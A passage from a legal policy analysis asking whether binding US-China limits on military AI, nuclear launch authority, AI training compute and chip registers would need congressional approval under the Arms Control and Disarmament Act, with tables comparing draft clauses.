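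A broad ban like this is easier to check but takes away more weapons, so the President would find it harder to argue that it was minor. The two authors also discuss controls on the computing hardware behind AI. These controls could cover military data centers and raise separate questions about the meaning of "armaments".

### Rules on use, testing and notification

Most rules on how weapons are used do not reduce the number or kind of weapons a country has. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on uncrewed ships and other autonomous vessels, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under it, governments could set rules for how these vessels behave near other ships and how armed ones signal that they may use force. Nixon made the original agreement without Congress, and a President could almost certainly make one on autonomous vessels the same way.

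After the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent described an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This would restrict the United States even less, because a human commander already orders every major American operation. A court or a State Department lawyer might also doubt that the phrase was precise enough to bind anyone.

A rule that a person must approve each strike would in practice ban weapons that choose their own targets, because they could not work as designed under it. The rule would therefore need approval for the same reasons as an explicit ban.

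Russia has objected to putting phrases like "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them, according to the Arms Control Association's factsheet. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as flexible. If a binding agreement used it, the United States could comply by following its present directive, but an agreement that defined human control strictly might prohibit weapons the Pentagon wants.

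Testing standards are usually easier to classify, because they govern how a government decides to field a weapon and don't normally restrict which weapons it can have. The Senate committee's draft shows what an agreement might include: realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, a way for people to take manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The President could probably accept such standards without a treaty or statute.

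A standard could still become a limit if it was too strict. If every autonomous weapon had to be proved incapable of attacking the wrong target, probably none would pass. An agreement could also limit American forces by giving China a veto over weapons that failed a test, or by leaving out the emergency waiver that the Pentagon now allows itself. Without that waiver, commanders might not get a weapon they needed in a war.

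An agreement that doesn't need approval under the Act could still need a vote in Congress for funding. Under the committee's draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work as expected, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. A President can't commit the country to spend money without Congress, so a promise of thorough testing might depend on Congress funding it.

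Agreements to notify each other or exchange information are the least likely to need approval under the Act. Like the hot line, the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could become a binding agreement without a vote in Congress. The two countries could also promise to tell each other about certain failures of military AI. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon to keep a central record of such failures, although secrecy laws might restrict what officials could share.

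### Could the President promise that no AI will authorize a nuclear launch?

Suppose the United States and China sign a text that includes this clause: "Neither Party shall permit an artificial intelligence system to authorize the launch of a nuclear weapon." The words "Party" and "shall" suggest that the clause creates a legal duty, unlike the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi. The need for approval would then depend on whether the clause limits American forces in a militarily significant way.

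The clause restricts only who, or what, may decide to launch. The United States would keep every warhead, missile, bomber and submarine it has, and the President could still order a launch at any time, so the clause looks like a rule of conduct rather than a limit on armaments. It also concerns the President's own role as Commander in Chief, where the constitutional case for acting alone is unusually strong.

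A critic could reply that the clause rules out a military system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed everyone with authority to order a launch. Such a system might deter an enemy from trying to destroy the American leadership. On this view, the clause bans a future weapon, and such a ban would normally count as a limit on armaments. The United States could build the system and leave it switched off without breaking the clause, but a system it could never lawfully switch on would have little value.

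The clause is somewhat better described as a rule of conduct, because the United States could still use all its nuclear weapons for every purpose they now serve. Whether launch software is itself an "armament" would make little difference, because the software belongs to a command system that the armed forces operate.

Existing policy makes the clause look like a commitment of little military significance. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases when informing and carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. If the United States would never have let an AI system make the decision, the clause rules out nothing it would have done.

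But a later President could abandon the policy much faster than a treaty can be changed, and section 1638 would be a weak obstacle. How much the clause matters therefore depends partly on how long it lasts and how easily the United States could leave. If either country could withdraw on six months' notice, the United States could probably leave before it had built and tested an automatic system. A permanent clause with no right of withdrawal would limit it more seriously.

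Some senators would probably object that China could cheat. Lamberth and Scharre think that an adversary probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command. This is a good reason to doubt the agreement's value, but it is less relevant to the Act, which concerns limits on American forces. Chinese cheating would affect whether the agreement needs approval mainly if it gave the United States a military need for an automatic system of its own.

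The President could probably make this promise alone. The Act applies only if the clause limits American forces or armaments and the limit is militarily significant. The President has a decent argument that neither condition is met, and only one of those arguments has to succeed. I am only moderately confident in this conclusion because no court has interpreted either phrase and no earlier agreement dealt with a machine's authority to launch.

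Changes to the wording could easily produce a different answer:

| Draft | Is approval needed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The two leaders affirm the need for human control over nuclear launch." | No | It creates no legal duty |
| "Neither Party shall permit an AI system to authorize a nuclear launch." | Probably not | It regulates who decides, and American policy already requires the same |
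| "Neither Party shall build a system able to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision." | Uncertain, so approval is safer | It bans equipment as well as conduct |
| "Neither Party shall use AI in nuclear warning or command systems." | Very probably | It could take away tools that commanders want for detecting and responding to an attack |

The last draft goes far beyond current American policy. A person can be "in the loop" while AI analyzes satellite data and recommends a response, so the policy doesn't exclude AI from these tasks.

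**Would a matching American law count as approval?** Section 1638 would not count, because in it Congress stated a policy about how the United States should use AI but did not authorize the President to promise China anything. The Senate committee's flat ban would help the President more if it became law. It would already bar American forces from letting AI decide on a launch, so the President could more easily argue that the promise was militarily insignificant and would need no further law to carry it out.

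Even the flat ban would not be "further affirmative legislation" authorizing the obligation. Congress can repeal a domestic ban at any time, but after a binding promise to China, the United States could not lift the ban without breaking the agreement. A law restricting the Pentagon does not authorize the President to give up that freedom. Congress could provide the authorization in the same bill by adding a sentence that allows the President to accept a reciprocal ban with China.

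## Would limits on AI chips, data centres and training need approval under the Act?

A binding cap on the AI models that the armed forces may train would probably need a treaty or a statute. A cap that applied only to private companies probably would not, though the question is close. A register of AI chips, open to foreign inspectors, would need approval only if it also gave foreigners a say in how the military uses its chips.

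Nobody appears to have published a legal analysis that applies the Act to AI, so these answers rest on the Act's wording and on analogies with older agreements. Whether limits on private companies need approval under the Act matters less, because the President would usually need a new law anyway to stop American companies from training models, and Congress could approve the promise to China in the same law.

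### A draft agreement to test

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants no one to build superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, but the text is specific enough to test against the Act.

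Its main limits apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, training is banned. Further training of an existing model is banned above 10²³.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, the government must report the training run in advance and share the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
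- **Below 10²² FLOP**, anyone may train without oversight.

The ban is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in 2025, took about three times the permitted computation. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

The draft also covers the specialized chips used to train and run AI. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Each government would register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The government would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a new international technical body would have to approve the move. Companies could still own their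 data centers.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It book website, has the same training thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the 2025 title in July 2026, and its abstract describes the same framework of FLOP limits and chip tracking.

The title changed from "treaty" to "agreement", and "shall" mostly disappeared, but neither change makes the text nonbinding. Each party still "agrees" to the training ban, and deadlines run from the day the agreement enters into force, as the State Department expects in a binding text. The new title is also weak evidence that the drafters wanted to avoid the Senate, because they described themselves in the earlier version as "not well-versed in international law".

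### Three clauses

In the draft, one sentence covers both public and private training. Each country agrees not to exceed the limits itself and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed them. For the Act, it helps to separate these duties and to treat the chip rules on their own:

1. **Private cap:** "Neither Party shall permit a private company to train an AI model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP."
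2. **Full cap:** The same limit applies to private companies and to each country's defense ministry and armed forces.
3. **Chip register:** "Each Party shall register its large clusters of AI chips and admit the other Party's inspectors to check the register."

Limits on AI chips, data centres and training all create a legal duty, and those on chips and data centres plainly set a cap. It is much less clear whether a cap on training limits "the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States", and whether it is militarily significant.

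### Why a training cap might be an arms limit

Congress defined arms control to include "armaments of all kinds", so the definition can cover a weapon that nobody had imagined in 1961. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". If a government built such a system and could control it, the system would be at least as dangerous as anything on the Act's list of nuclear, chemical and other weapons. A promise never to build one looks like a ban on a future weapon, which the Act probably covers.

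That argument works better for the ban on superintelligence than for the cap on training. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP can't destroy humanity, as the many existing models of that size show. The draft deals with this by presuming that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption can't change what Congress meant by "armaments", though negotiators may find it useful.

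A lawyer who wanted the Act to apply would do better to rely on the military value of AI models that already exist. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point to Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including one that was 27 years old, in every major operating system and browser. They conclude that a single company can now produce offensive cyber capability on a scale that governments can't match. That conclusion deserves some caution, because they also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's own model, largely wrote this part of the article. But the flaws would clearly be useful to a military trying to break into an enemy's computers.

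The American government also acts as if advanced AI matters to its armed forces. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives from June 2026, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. A stated aim of both is to speed up the adoption of advanced AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms earlier that year also suggests that advanced AI matters to the military.

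The effect on future forces may be the most persuasive point. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take no models away from the military on the day it began, but the MIRI researchers think their agreement might have to last for decades. During that time, the armed forces would go without every larger model they would otherwise have used for intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and weapons design. The loss could be enormous if the right comparison is with the forces the United States would have had without the limit.

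A training cap's effect on the military would depend partly on the rest of the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a compute cap by itself would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models people could still train. The MIRI draft addresses this by also restricting research, so the full draft would limit the military more than its training cap alone.

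### Why it might not be

Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control altogether, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. A missile is built to destroy things, while the same AI model can prepare court papers for one user, write scam emails for another and help a third design proteins. An inspector would see no difference between these uses. On this view, AI is closer to electricity or steel, which make a country stronger in war without being armaments.

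They argue that arms control can't work for AI because inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. This doesn't affect whether the Act applies, since a limit can legally bind the United States even if it is impossible to verify. But their description of AI as a general-purpose technology is relevant, because if everything with military value were an armament, the President would need approval for binding limits on oil, steel or cargo ships.

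But the category error concerns only half of the Act's phrase, which also covers limits on "the Armed Forces". Fuel is not a weapon, but a promise to halve the navy's fuel use would limit the navy. A cap on the AI models that the armed forces may build could likewise limit them, even if no AI model counts as an armament.

The argument from general use is therefore much more convincing for private companies. They own the chips and the models, and most of what they do with AI chips has nothing to do with war. A commercial model that helps people with their taxes, for example, is hard to describe as an armament "of the United States".

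The 1994 plutonium agreement, made without Congress's approval, also supports the view that limits on AI chips wouldn't need approval, since plutonium is much closer to a weapon than a chip is. But the United States had surplus plutonium, and no military has a comparable surplus of advanced AI, because old models don't substitute for new ones the way old plutonium does.

### How Congress has distinguished weapons from technology

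Congress has dealt with civilian technology before, in another section of the same Act, now 22 U.S.C. 2576. In 1975 it required agencies to give ACDA information about certain programs and required some budget requests to include an "arms control impact statement". Koplow explains in *Un-Repeal* that these statements were modeled on environmental impact statements and were meant to make officials think harder about major weapons programs.

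The section covered nuclear weapons programs and other expensive arms programs. It also covered "any other program involving weapons systems or technology" that might significantly affect arms control policy. ACDA thought "technology" included civilian technology, and that it could therefore demand a statement on the breeder reactor, a civilian reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The fuel is typically plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. The Energy Department replied that the phrase meant weapons systems or *weapons* technology.

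The Justice Department's OLC sided with the Energy Department in its *Memorandum Opinion for the General Counsel, Department of Energy* (27 February 1978), concluding that the duty did not extend to programs "not designed or intended to be applied as weapons". It reasoned that everything else in the section was about weapons, and that writers often put one adjective before two nouns to avoid repeating it. The House committee had also described the bill as dealing with defense programs. When Representative Simon proposed during the House debate to require reports on sales of nuclear material to other countries, the presiding member ruled the proposal out of order because the section concerned only defense systems.

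Less than six months later, in a law of 8 August 1978, Congress replaced "weapons systems or technology" with "technology with potential military application or weapons systems", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Arms control information*. With "technology" first, nobody could argue that "weapons" described it. The notes don't give a reason for the change, but it was very probably a response to OLC's opinion, because it removes the opinion's grammatical argument.

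Congress's auditors also checked how agencies carried out the duty. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (September 1978) reported that 300 items in the Defense and Energy budgets met the criteria, but that the executive branch's statements that March had covered only about half of them.

This history can support either side. A lawyer could argue that the Act covers AI because Congress rejected a narrow reading of the Act as soon as the executive branch adopted one. But Congress did so by adding words, which suggests that the older words didn't clearly cover civilian technology. It added no such words to the approval requirement, which still refers only to "Armed Forces or armaments".

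In the 1994 law, Congress both rewrote the approval requirement and amended the section on information. It repealed the requirement for impact statements but kept the duty to supply information about "technology with potential military application". That wording would fit AI chips very well, but Congress did not use it in the approval requirement. The difference is sensible, since Congress may want information about many technologies without having to vote on every agreement that affects one of them.

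This is good evidence that "armaments" doesn't include general-purpose chips and models, but it is much less informative about the military's own AI. OLC's 1978 test depended on what a program was designed or intended for, and a model that the Pentagon trains to select targets would count as a weapons program even under that test. The section on information also doesn't use the phrase "Armed Forces", so it isn't evidence of how broadly that phrase applies.

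### Applying this to the three clauses

**The private cap** probably needs no approval under the Act, because it restricts companies that mostly make civilian products and leaves the Pentagon free to train models of any size.

The main doubt is how useful the Pentagon's freedom to build its own models would be. It gets advanced models from commercial suppliers and could not quickly replace their engineers and data centers. If it could not build its own models for ten years, a cap on private companies would restrict the military almost as much as a direct cap would. The private cap would then resemble a promise that no American factory will build missiles, which should count as an arms limit even though it restricts only factories. But a missile is an armament wherever it is made, while a general AI model probably isn't, and this difference makes the case against coverage slightly stronger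 than the case for it.

Negotiators could make the answer much clearer by exempting training done for the military. The cap on private training would then almost certainly fall outside the Act. But China would be unlikely to accept the exemption unless its own military got the same one, and the agreement would then leave out some of the most dangerous AI.

The full cap probably needs approval. It would limit what the armed forces may build, and they could not avoid it by buying larger models from companies, because the companies would be under the same limit. Some of the models would support weapons directly, and the rest would still be tools of the armed forces, like radar or command systems.

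The closest older agreement may be the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. This made very large new warheads harder to develop, though it didn't limit how many warheads a country could have. A training cap would also restrict a step in development rather than the finished product. The United States made the test ban as an Article II treaty, and the Senate consented to it in 1990. That doesn't prove the 1961 Act required a treaty, but it doesn't support a President accepting such a cap alone.

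A President might argue that the full cap is militarily insignificant because either country could leave. But the MIRI draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice, during which the other members may act to ensure that it doesn't keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Leaving would therefore not quickly restore what the military had given up. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about that long. A shorter period would help the President's argument, though probably not enough for a cap this strict.

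A chip register normally needs no approval under the Act. Congress listed inspection and verification as forms of arms control but required approval only for commitments to "reduce or limit". A register does neither, because a country that reports its chips and admits inspectors can still buy as many chips as it likes.

Under another provision, the Secretary of State may put arms inspection systems into effect only "as authorized by law", according to the text in *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The Secretary would therefore need legal authority to run the chip register if the register is part of American arms control. This is easier to satisfy than the approval requirement because it doesn't require *further* legislation, so an existing statute might be enough.

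The register in the MIRI draft goes further than the simple clause. The international technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, and China could veto its decisions. If the rule covered military chips, China could stop the Pentagon from moving chips to a new base. That would limit the armed forces in the ordinary sense of "limit". If it also kept important computing power away from commanders, the President would need approval under the Act.

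| Clause | Does it limit forces or armaments? | Is it militarily significant? | Is approval needed under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cap | Probably not, unless the military has no other source of models | Possibly | Probably not, with low confidence |
| Full cap | Probably, because it restricts what the armed forces may build | Very likely if it lasts for years | Probably, with fairly high confidence |
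| Chip register with inspection only | No | Rarely | No, with high confidence |
| Chip register with a foreign veto over military chips | Probably | Likely | Probably, with moderate confidence |

The MIRI draft as a whole would need approval, since its training ban has no exemption for the military. But Congress's approval might not cover later changes to the training limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten them immediately for up to 30 days without American consent. Longer changes would require both the United States and China to agree. If Congress had authorized a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the President's representative later voted to lower it to 10²³, that vote would arguably be a new action obligating the country to a stricter limit, and so would need its own approval. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in its original approval how far the limits may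 move.

### Why binding companies would probably take a law anyway

If the Act doesn't apply to the private cap, the President could promise China that no American company would train a model above the limit, but the promise would not by itself give the government power to stop a company from doing so. A President who, without a statute, ordered companies to stop training AI models would face much the same objection that defeated Truman in the steel seizure case.

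Existing statutes give the executive branch some of the power it would need to limit AI, and more power over AI companies than many people had assumed. In 2023 a Biden executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilization, to require companies to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 his administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Center for American Progress calls this unprecedented and says it forced the company to withdraw the models from public access.

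But export controls regulate what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and a company that trains a model in Texas and shares it with no one may not have exported anything. Requiring a company to report a training run is also much less restrictive than banning it. A President might try to stretch these laws to cover a permanent cap, but the affected companies would have a lot of money at stake and, unlike most critics of an arms agreement, a clear right to sue.

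Relying on these statutes would also make it harder for the President to argue that the agreement rests on the Constitution alone and so is not an action under "any other Act".

Scher and colleagues expect Congress to legislate. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which Congress passed after the United States ratified the treaty, and to the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. They also suggest that the government could centralize chips by taking private property for public use. The Constitution requires compensation for such takings, so Congress would have to provide money, possibly a lot of it.

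As with a domestic ban on AI launch decisions, a law that restricts AI companies would satisfy the Arms Control and Disarmament Act only if it also authorized the international commitment. If Congress only banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the President could enforce the ban at home but would have no authority from Congress to promise China that the ban would last.

The answer is different if Congress passes a law to carry out a named agreement that the President has signed but that has not yet taken effect. By ordering companies to obey the agreement's limits, Congress would very likely have accepted them. But a law that mentioned only companies might not authorize limits on the Pentagon. The safest law would expressly authorize the President to accept the agreement for the United States, including its armed forces.

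### Two proposals in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence that resembles MIRI's in purpose. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says no "person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the summary compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

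The bill would also make it American policy to "pursue international agreements" against superintelligence. That would only be an instruction to negotiate, so the President would still have to return to Congress with any agreement that limited American forces.

It is also unclear whether the ban would apply to the military. Courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute doesn't include the federal government, though the word "entity" might change that. If the ban did cover the military, a President could argue that an international ban on superintelligence was militarily insignificant because the armed forces were already forbidden to build it. Critics could reply that Congress can repeal the domestic ban much more easily than it can end an agreement with China. The comparison with nuclear weapons in the sponsors' summary would also give critics some evidence that members of Congress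 regard superintelligence as a kind of weapon, although a sponsor's summary of a new bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1961 or 1994.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would regulate companies more gradually. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This could give the executive branch much of the domestic power it needs for the private cap, and the evaluators could supply information for a chip register. But Transformer's account doesn't suggest that the draft authorizes a binding promise to another country, so its sponsors would have to add that authority.

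Neither proposal has become law. If Congress wanted either one to serve as approval for a future agreement, it could state which limits the President may accept, for how long, and whether they may cover the armed forces.

### What the 2026 accords commit the United States to

None of the general AI accords of 2026 appears to need approval under the Act.

The White House accord of 29 September is between President Trump and six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The Free Press Journal's headline, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls the accord "morally binding", and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary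 Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. No foreign government is a party, so the United States took on no obligation to another country, and nothing in the reported terms limits US forces.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States didn't sign, so the Act doesn't apply to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, but an American company can't create an international obligation for its government.

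The arrangement with China comes closest to an agreement between states. After Xi Jinping's visit in September, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same sentences but wrote "AI" throughout, although the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Because the announcements use different names for their subject, they probably weren't drafted as a legal text.

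Both governments wrote that they had "agreed" to set up the channel. The State Department reserves that word for binding documents, but its use in a press release is weak evidence of a binding commitment. Berkowitz also reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Such vagueness makes a legal obligation less likely.

The talks then moved toward testing. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States hoped to use the Shenzhen summit to build a channel for risk warnings with China and to compare standards for testing large models, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (凤凰网) in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would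 happen after an alert.

Even if the two countries made all of this legally binding, the President could agree to it without a treaty or statute, because warning each other about incidents and comparing tests don't reduce or limit anyone's forces. MIRI's suggested path to its agreement starts similarly, with communication channels and advance notice of major training runs, and adds verified limits later. A President could probably take those early steps alone and would need approval under the Act only once the limits applied to the armed forces.

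The State Department publishes binding agreements on one website and reportable nonbinding instruments on another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. If it publishes a text of the incident-channel arrangement with China, the choice of website will show whether its lawyers think the United States has accepted a legal obligation.
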